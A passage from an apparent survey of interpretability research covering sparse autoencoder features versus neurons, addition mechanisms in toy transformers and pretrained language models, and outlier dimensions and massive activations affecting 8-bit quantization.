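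Paulo and colleagues built a cheaper procedure for explaining SAE features in two larger models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reads 40 short excerpts that activate a feature and writes a description. Another model then uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. Descriptions for a million features cost about $200.

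This yes-or-no test suits SAE features, which are inactive on almost all text. Many neurons in modern models are never exactly zero, so a description of their strong activations leaves out a lot of weak activity. SAE features may therefore score better partly because training forces them to be sparse.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports this explanation with a model trained to keep only its strongest neuron activations. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.6%, a relative improvement of 43% over its score for an ordinary model with the same loss, which must have been about 61%. Making the neurons sparse was enough to make them much easier to explain, without a sparse autoencoder.

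SAE features also have drawbacks. Paulo and colleagues compared two autoencoders for Gemma 2, one with 131,000 features and one with 16,000. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the larger autoencoder's features were active at most 200 times, compared with about 10% of the smaller one's. The number of rare features found therefore depends on the size of the autoencoder. Autoencoders also reconstruct the activations only approximately, so part of the model's computation remains unexplained.

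### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Those comparisons used the output that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream, where features need not line up with single coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden units instead, the circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller.

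They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. As in the search for circuits in Pythia, they multiplied a gradient by the change in the neuron's activation between two prompts, here one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. But they computed the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats nonlinear steps as linear, then tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

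About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough to reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly, and about 100 were enough to control it. These circuits were about as small as circuits built from SAE features. The sentences included difficult cases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". But even small models can do verb agreement, so the result doesn't show that circuits for harder tasks would be as small. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons for single steps of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state when the question asks for the state's capital.

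In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts, recorded the five most important neurons in each layer for each prediction, and grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected. Their measure of importance recovered 17 of 28 neurons that another team had linked to addition.

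They then tested whether each group was necessary and sufficient on new prompts. If p is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, a group passes when

KL(p ‖ p without the group) ≥ 0.7 and KL(p ‖ p with only the group) ≤ 0.2,

where KL measures how far the distribution has moved. "With only the group" means that they ablated the other MLP neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. Removing all the neurons in those layers except these few also had to change the prediction substantially.

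One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Ablating the group moved the prediction by a median KL of 4.99, while ablating all but a few of the other neurons in those layers moved it by 0.053. Removing any single neuron from the group made almost no difference, even though one of them produced most of the effect when it was the only one left. Huang and colleagues intervened on one neuron at a time, which could easily miss such a group. Not every group is redundant in this way. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron ruined the prediction.

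Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. The share fell to 3.3% when a single group had to explain at least 12 layers. These explanations are partial, because the rest of the model was left running, and most of the behaviour they cover is fairly simple. Among the explained prompts that Shilov and colleagues could classify, common phrases made up 31.3%, and retrieval and computation only 2.9%. They note that their method examines only the last token of a prompt and can miss groups, so the true share could be higher.

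### What grows with the model

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata and Shilov at the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the most detailed case so far for studying neurons in a recent model. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that strongly activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

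This accuracy is far better than anything in the 2023 project, but the task is easier because telling passages with a strong activation from random text does not require predicting the neuron's value at every token. When a model simulated the strong activations token by token, it recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

The Goodfire team measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the share of neurons that must stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, and it also fell with size in the three other families of non-mixture models. But the number of neurons that must stay on rose with size in all four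 families.

| Family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

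A larger model normally has a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms and the test is somewhat stricter. This probably exaggerates the increase in the number of neurons needed. Even so, explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would mean considering several times as many neurons as GPT-2 small has in total.

Mixture-of-experts models may make individual neurons easier to explain. Herbst and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in these models are less polysemantic. Part of the reason may be that each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the model's routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not repeat this check on the Qwen model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on which token comes in.

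The claim that a single neuron becomes harder to explain as models grow now rests mainly on the 2023 scores, which came from an explainer that wrote worse explanations than people and a scoring method that missed many errors. The counts in OPT and Pythia suggest that some neurons become more specific with size, at least in early layers and for simple properties. There is much better evidence that larger models use more neurons for each prediction, so the whole computation becomes harder to explain even if the average neuron does not.

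To test the original claim properly, researchers would have to explain neurons at matching depths in several sizes of one model family, using the same strong explainer, and check both what activates each neuron and how it affects the output. The choice of text would matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense text, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. An explanation that works only on ordinary text would do little to help predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations.

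## Addition in toy models and in pretrained language models

Researchers understand how a one-layer transformer does modular addition in more detail than almost any other mechanism in a neural network. Several teams have since studied ordinary addition in pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. They disagree about whether these models follow an algorithm or rely on many partial rules.

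### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that grokked when trained to add two numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

The trained network represents each number as an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles. The wrapping needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The attention and MLP layers produce the combined angle according to the standard identities

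cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output layer then rotates back by the angle of each possible answer *c* and adds up the results for all the frequencies in use. Apart from the weight given to each frequency,

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

At frequency 14, for instance, 60 has an angle of 156.1° and 70 has an angle of 242.1°. Their sum is 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is the angle of 17. The cosine for 17 is therefore 1, the highest possible value. But 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 at this frequency, so its cosine is almost as high. The table, which uses three frequencies only as an illustration, shows how the other two distinguish 17 from 25.

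| Possible answer to 60 + 70 (mod 113) | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 41 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.306 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.827 |
| 28 | −0.651 | −0.834 | 0.998 | −0.487 |
| 30 | −0.768 | 0.986 | −0.207 | 0.011 |

At each frequency, some wrong answer scores nearly as well as the right one, but it is a different wrong answer each time.

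The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Its output matrix had about ten independent directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. Replacing parts of the network with the corresponding parts of the formula did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Results were broadly the same with other numbers of layers and other primes. Chughtai and colleagues reproduced the finding for addition modulo 113 as the case of their matrix algorithm where the matrices are rotations.

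### Other algorithms for the same task

Even toy models trained on this one task can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the "clock" algorithm and described another, the "pizza" algorithm, which some networks use instead. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs. The pizza starts from the average of the two points on the circle, which takes only addition:

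½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

and similarly for the sines. The average lies in the direction of half the combined angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity and gives the angle of the answer. The first factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For such pairs the signal is weak, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

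Training settings affect which algorithm forms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that a single network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. One-layer transformers use three to eight, while one-layer networks without attention use as many as the modulus allows, which would be 56 for modulo 113.

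An unsuitable measure can also make a simple algorithm look complicated. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks used all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they found this because they measured frequencies in the way that suits addition. A transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the analysis shows that the network uses only a few frequencies.

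### Fourier features in language models

In base 10, the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate. A language model could represent these patterns as angles, even though ordinary addition has no wrap-around. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning it to add two numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They used the logit lens to see which answers each attention and MLP layer promoted. For 15 + 93, some layers promoted every number close to 108, while others promoted every even number or every number ending in 8.

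Researchers described the model's addition in terms of Fourier features, which represent a number by its position on several circles of different periods. The most prominent short periods were 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the model depends on these features, the researchers filtered out either the long-period features, which give a number's rough size, or the short-period ones, which give its remainders.

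| What Zhou and colleagues removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this explanation. The model's answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100 without slow waves in the MLP layers, and they were off by less than 6 without fast waves in the attention layers.

The evidence for models without fine-tuning is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in GPT-J and in Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 when the prompt included four examples. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, they could examine only the answers. Between 87% and 100% of those models' errors were multiples of 10, but mistakes in carrying a digit would also produce such errors.

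Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a fixed matrix applied to

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, the fitted curve would be a helix, which goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. The fit was tested by patching activations in GPT-J. Restoring the full activation for *a* raised the logit of the correct sum by up to 8.34, and restoring only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by at most 3.09.

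In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 do most of the copying of the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a + b*, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm.

That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They show that the models form a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that produces it from the helices for the two numbers being added. They note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this step in the toy model either. A pizza-like method could also end with the angle of the sum, so finding that angle does not show which method the model used. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. On three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose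 summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

The two studies also differ on where the last digit comes from. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find that MLP layers do most of the computation. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, or the attention layers may be passing on a result from earlier MLP layers. In GPT-J, five of the 20 most important heads take the helix for the sum from earlier MLP layers and write it to the output. Such heads would appear to promote the right last digit without having computed it.

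### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic without any single algorithm. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each MLP layer in the model's second half were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic performance.

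Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 and compared the pattern with a list of simple rules. One neuron is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others are active when the first number is even, or when the result has a 6 in the tens place. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of suitable answers, and together they make the correct answer the most likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons in Llama-3-8B to at least one rule.

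This figure depends on a fairly loose standard. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60% of its strongest activations were on problems that fit the rule, and the list contained many overlapping ranges, remainders and digit patterns. The ablations are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons whose rules fit a particular problem also reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not. They repeated this test on the other three models and got similar results, though the effect was stronger in Llama-3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

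The rules also help explain Llama-3-8B's errors. The neurons whose rules fitted a problem contributed less in total to the correct answer when the model got the problem wrong than when it got it right. The errors were not due to too few rules applying, since slightly more neurons fitted the problems it got wrong.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters each reuse a compact set of arithmetic heuristic neurons across symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures. The model therefore had the right neurons for the failed format but did not activate them correctly.

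*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out that the last digit is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When asked for its method, the model described the usual school procedure of carrying the 1. Naganna and colleagues list the feature-based account as an alternative to the bag of heuristics, but the two are easy to reconcile, because a rule about a range gives the rough size and a rule about the last digit gives the exact answer within that range.

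### Six months after August

Months, weekdays and hours wrap round, so the toy model's algorithm should suit questions about them. Language models also represent months and weekdays on circles, so one might expect a model to answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round the circle of months.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition. For example, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

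They first looked for the part of the activations that carries each piece of information, such as the starting month, by training a small set of directions so that swapping the activations along them between prompts would change the answer predictably. For example, swapping in "October" from another prompt should change the answer to "two months after April" from June to December. The model, they found, combines the starting month and the number of months in the MLP of layer 18. They could not reliably detect a circle of months for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the model cannot be using one for the addition itself.

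Next, the researchers swapped activations between the two kinds of problem. Inserting the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, inserting the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, and sometimes 114. Across all swaps from months to addition, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the swap, which would not happen if the model had already wrapped 15 around to 3.

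Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gets month questions wrong because it fails to convert a correct sum to a month. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, yet inserting its activations from that question into an addition problem can produce the correct sum, 30. Among the month questions it got wrong, 63% of these swaps produced the correct sum.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer 18 MLP. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None has a period of 12, which would suit months. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

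Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but does not add with it. This is a clear reason to be careful about generalizing from the circles found in toy models. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

### Rules and waves as descriptions of the same neurons

"The sum is even" is a simple rule, but it is also a wave with period 2. The rule "the sum *n* ends in 8" can be written exactly as a sum of waves:

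(1/10) Σₘ cos(2πm(n − 8)/10), for m = 0 to 9,

which equals 1 if *n* ends in 8 and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, it contains waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues found four of these five. A rule such as "between 150 and 180" consists mainly of slow waves. The bag of heuristics and Fourier features could therefore be two descriptions of the same neurons, at least for addition.

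Both descriptions fit neurons in the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as waves in *a*, *b* and *a + b*. Replacing the real inputs with these fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are involved but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism.

The descriptions differ in how much organisation they imply. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons divide neatly by period, which an unordered collection of rules gives no reason to expect. The neurons for one period write to the same circle, their outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct remainder, and the groups do not interfere with each other. This looks more like parts of one algorithm than a set of unrelated rules. But many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found have gaps. A neuron may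 be active for most problems with an even first number but not for 226 − 68, and a description in terms of clean waves would have to treat that exception as noise.

The two accounts could be tested by checking which one better predicts the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's 28 neurons for new pairs of numbers. For now, the evidence favours a shared, imperfect algorithm for addition in this model. There is less reason to expect such an algorithm for the other operations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons differed between any two operations. Multiplication in Llama-3-8B also needed 20 attention heads, compared with six for addition.

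### What size explains and what training explains

The toy models and the language models differ in much more than size. Nanda and colleagues' network learned a single task with a fixed modulus. A language model learns from text, where numbers are written in base 10 and stand for prices, dates and quantities.

Zhou and colleagues compared models of the same size that were trained differently. When they trained GPT-2 XL on addition from scratch, it reached 94.4% accuracy and developed no Fourier features. It approximated the sum and was often off by one. GPT-2 small, trained the same way, reached 54%. When they gave it the number vectors from its pretrained version and kept those fixed, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. The features therefore came from pretraining on text, and GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, was large enough to use them.

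Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked why so many language models represent numbers with the same periods. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. The same peaks appear in data on how often each number occurs in text, so they are weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about remainders. A better test is whether a simple classifier can predict a number's remainder from the model's vector for that number. The table gives the classifier's score, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Mamba is a language model that does not use the transformer design.

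| Model | Parameters | Remainder after dividing by 2 | By 10 | By 3 | By 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 99.4 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.8 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
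| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

The remainders that matter in base 10 are as easy to read in GPT-2 small as in a model more than 5,000 times its size. Remainders after division by 3 or 7 are readable only in some of the larger models. Size cannot be the only reason, since remainders after division by 3 are easier to read in Mamba-2.8B than in the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B, and harder to read in GPT-2 XL than in the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

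To separate the causes, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. A transformer scored 85 on the remainder after division by 10. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, scored about 0 even though its peaks were larger. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurred overall, the transformer's peaks remained but its score also fell to chance. Both the peaks and the readable remainders developed gradually during training, without the sudden change seen in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues found that the arithmetic rules in Pythia-6.9B also built up gradually, and saw no sign of an earlier, different mechanism.

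Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and found that what the models learned depended on the tokenizer. When every number was a single token, the representation varied with the random seed and the training method. When long numbers were split into blocks of three digits, the models always learned the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the split turns ordinary addition into several modular additions. Zhou and colleagues used only single-token numbers, which fits their failure to find Fourier features in GPT-2 XL when they trained it from scratch.

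Some newer models write numbers one digit at a time, which raises a problem that the single-token studies avoid. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leading digits first, so it has to anticipate what the later columns will carry over. Wen and colleagues found that it represents the carry as a continuous quantity,

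Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. Errors are most common when Φ is close to a whole number, where a little noise is enough to change the carry. A toy model that adds two single tokens never has to carry, so it could not have revealed this mechanism.

Within the Llama 3 family, there is little sign that model size changes the basic method for addition. Naganna and colleagues found similar neurons in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Nikankin and colleagues found similar results at 8 and 70 billion. There is much less evidence for small language models, because these studies did not trace addition in any pretrained model below a billion parameters.

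## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the rest across many tokens. Researchers in this field have mostly started with findings from a small model and then looked for the same thing in larger ones, but outlier dimensions became known as something that only large models have. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reported that they suddenly spread through the whole network at about 6.7 billion parameters. If so, someone who studied only small models would have missed dimensions that large models depend on heavily.

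Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions. A massive activation is a single extreme value at one token and one coordinate, and its value hardly depends on the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the median magnitude is about 0.2 and the largest is 2,622. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. They are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

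An outlier dimension has large values at many tokens, but they are usually much less extreme than massive activations. Sun and colleagues applied the definition from *LLM.int8()* to Llama 2 and found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25 in the 13-billion-parameter model, none of which contained a massive activation.

### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because storing all larger values more precisely kept compression from harming the model. They set the other two thresholds so that only one dimension would qualify in their smallest model, which means the definition allows for outliers in small models.

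The table shows eight of the ten models they examined. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The last column gives the average of the highest attention weight at each token, before and after the researchers set the outlier dimensions to zero.

| Model | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value of the most common outlier | Highest attention weight, before and after |
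|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 | 45%, 19% |
| Meta, 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 | 32%, 24% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 | 41%, 25% |
| Meta, 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 | 39%, 15% |
| Meta, 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 | 45%, 13% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 | 55%, 10% |
| Meta, 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 | 35%, 13% |
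| Meta, 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 | 37%, 16% |

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while doing the same to seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

The jump between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters compares models from two families, because the 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model is Meta's. Within Meta's family, there is still a large increase between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but model size more than doubles over that range. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also had more affected layers and tokens than the 2.7-billion-parameter one, so the spread does not always increase with size.

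Dettmers and colleagues noted that the growth looks sudden when plotted against parameter count but smooth when plotted against perplexity. They concluded that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, which is affected by its size and the amount and quality of its training data. Similarly, some abilities have been argued to seem sudden because of the chosen axis or score. This explanation fits the number of outlier dimensions well, since that number never falls as perplexity improves. It fits the share of affected layers less well, since that share rose from 62% to 100% while perplexity fell only from 13.8 to 13.3.

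### How one outlier ruins 8-bit rounding

Dettmers and colleagues were trying to make large models fit into less memory by quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit method scales a set of numbers so that the largest becomes 127 and rounds the rest to whole numbers:

q = round(127 · x / max|x|).

To recover the numbers, the computer multiplies q by max|x| / 127. In the table, the same four numbers go through this procedure twice, once alone and once with an outlier of 60, about the size found in the 13-billion-parameter model.

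| Original value | Recovered value, no outlier | Recovered value, with an outlier of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.205 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.504 | −0.472 |
| 1.3 | 1.307 | 1.417 |
| −2.0 | −2.000 | −1.890 |

With the outlier, neighbouring levels are 0.47 apart, and every value between −0.24 and 0.24 rounds to zero. The other dimensions in these models usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5, so they use only 15 of the 255 available levels. Giving each token its own scale doesn't solve the problem, because an outlier dimension is large at nearly every token.

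Simple rounding raised the perplexity of Meta's 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which made it worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter model after the same treatment. But the increase was largest in the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Its perplexity rose from 25.65 to 87.76, so testing that model would also have revealed a problem. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, perplexity rose by less than 5%.

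The problem was, however, harder to fix in the largest model. A method that uses finer scales and allows for values that lie mostly on one side of zero brought the smallest model back to 25.72 but left the largest at 13.47. To repair the largest model fully, Dettmers and colleagues had to store the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits.

### Outliers in BERT and GPT-2

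Researchers had described outlier dimensions in much smaller models a year earlier. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined BERT's layer normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. They looked for coordinates where both the scaling factor and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers, and relaxed this rule somewhat for two of the models.

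BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Setting their scaling factors and biases to zero changed only 48 of more than 100 million parameters, but it raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of coordinates left the loss at about 2.31. The effect was weaker in smaller versions of BERT but still clear in BERT-small, which has four layers.

| Model | Loss, intact | Loss, outlier coordinates disabled |
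|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 5.49 |

Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a BERT-medium model themselves. One coordinate began to stand out after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss started to fall, and then gradually moved away from the others.

In GPT-2 large, disabling the most important dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. The researchers suggested that a larger model might be more robust, but *LLM.int8()* later led people to expect the opposite. Disabling six dimensions together increased perplexity more than 300-fold, so testing them one at a time would have underestimated their effect.

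One possible reason outliers appear at every model size is that some tokens are much more common than others, and small models also need to predict the common ones. *LLM.int8()* cites evidence from *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022), which relates the outliers to how often tokens occur in the training text. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) presents outliers as a way for language models to favour frequent tokens.

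### Training choices that prevent the damage

OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost the same size, but 8-bit rounding harms OPT much more. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* by training models with the same architecture and varying only the training settings. At 6 billion parameters, rounding reduced performance by 1.36% when weight decay was very weak (0.001) and by 0.09% when it was stronger (0.1). Limiting the size of each update also reduced the harm from rounding. Dropout increased it, as did training in fp16, a 16-bit number format with a narrower range than the alternative, bf16.

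They then combined the best settings in a 52-billion-parameter model. Rounding changed its average performance on eight tasks by less than 0.3%. On three of these tasks it lost 0.01%, while OPT-66B had lost about 42%. So a model nearly eight times larger than the supposed threshold can avoid the problem.

These experiments explain more about rounding than about outlier dimensions. None of the versions that Ahmadian and colleagues trained had values that reached the threshold of 6, and when they adapted the definition, the number of outliers did not clearly predict the damage from rounding. The overall spread of the activations predicted it better. Changing a single setting also had only a small effect compared with OPT's 42% loss, so something else probably contributed to that loss. Size still mattered in one respect. They began with 410-million-parameter models, but rounding harmed these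 so little that they had to move to 6 billion parameters to compare the settings.

### Massive activations in GPT-2, Llama and other families

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in models from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Phi-2. The largest exceed 15,000 in Llama-2-70B. The positions of these activations vary even within a model family. In Llama-2-13B, they occur only at the first token, as in GPT-2, but in Llama-2-70B they also occur at some words and numbers with little meaning of their own.

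To test what these values do, the team changed them at the layer where they first appear.

| Llama 2 model | Perplexity, intact | Massive activations set to zero | Massive activations set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| 13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |

The models depend on these values, but the values don't carry information about the text. They work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. The result is also an extreme example of how zeroing a component and replacing it with its average can lead to opposite conclusions about it.

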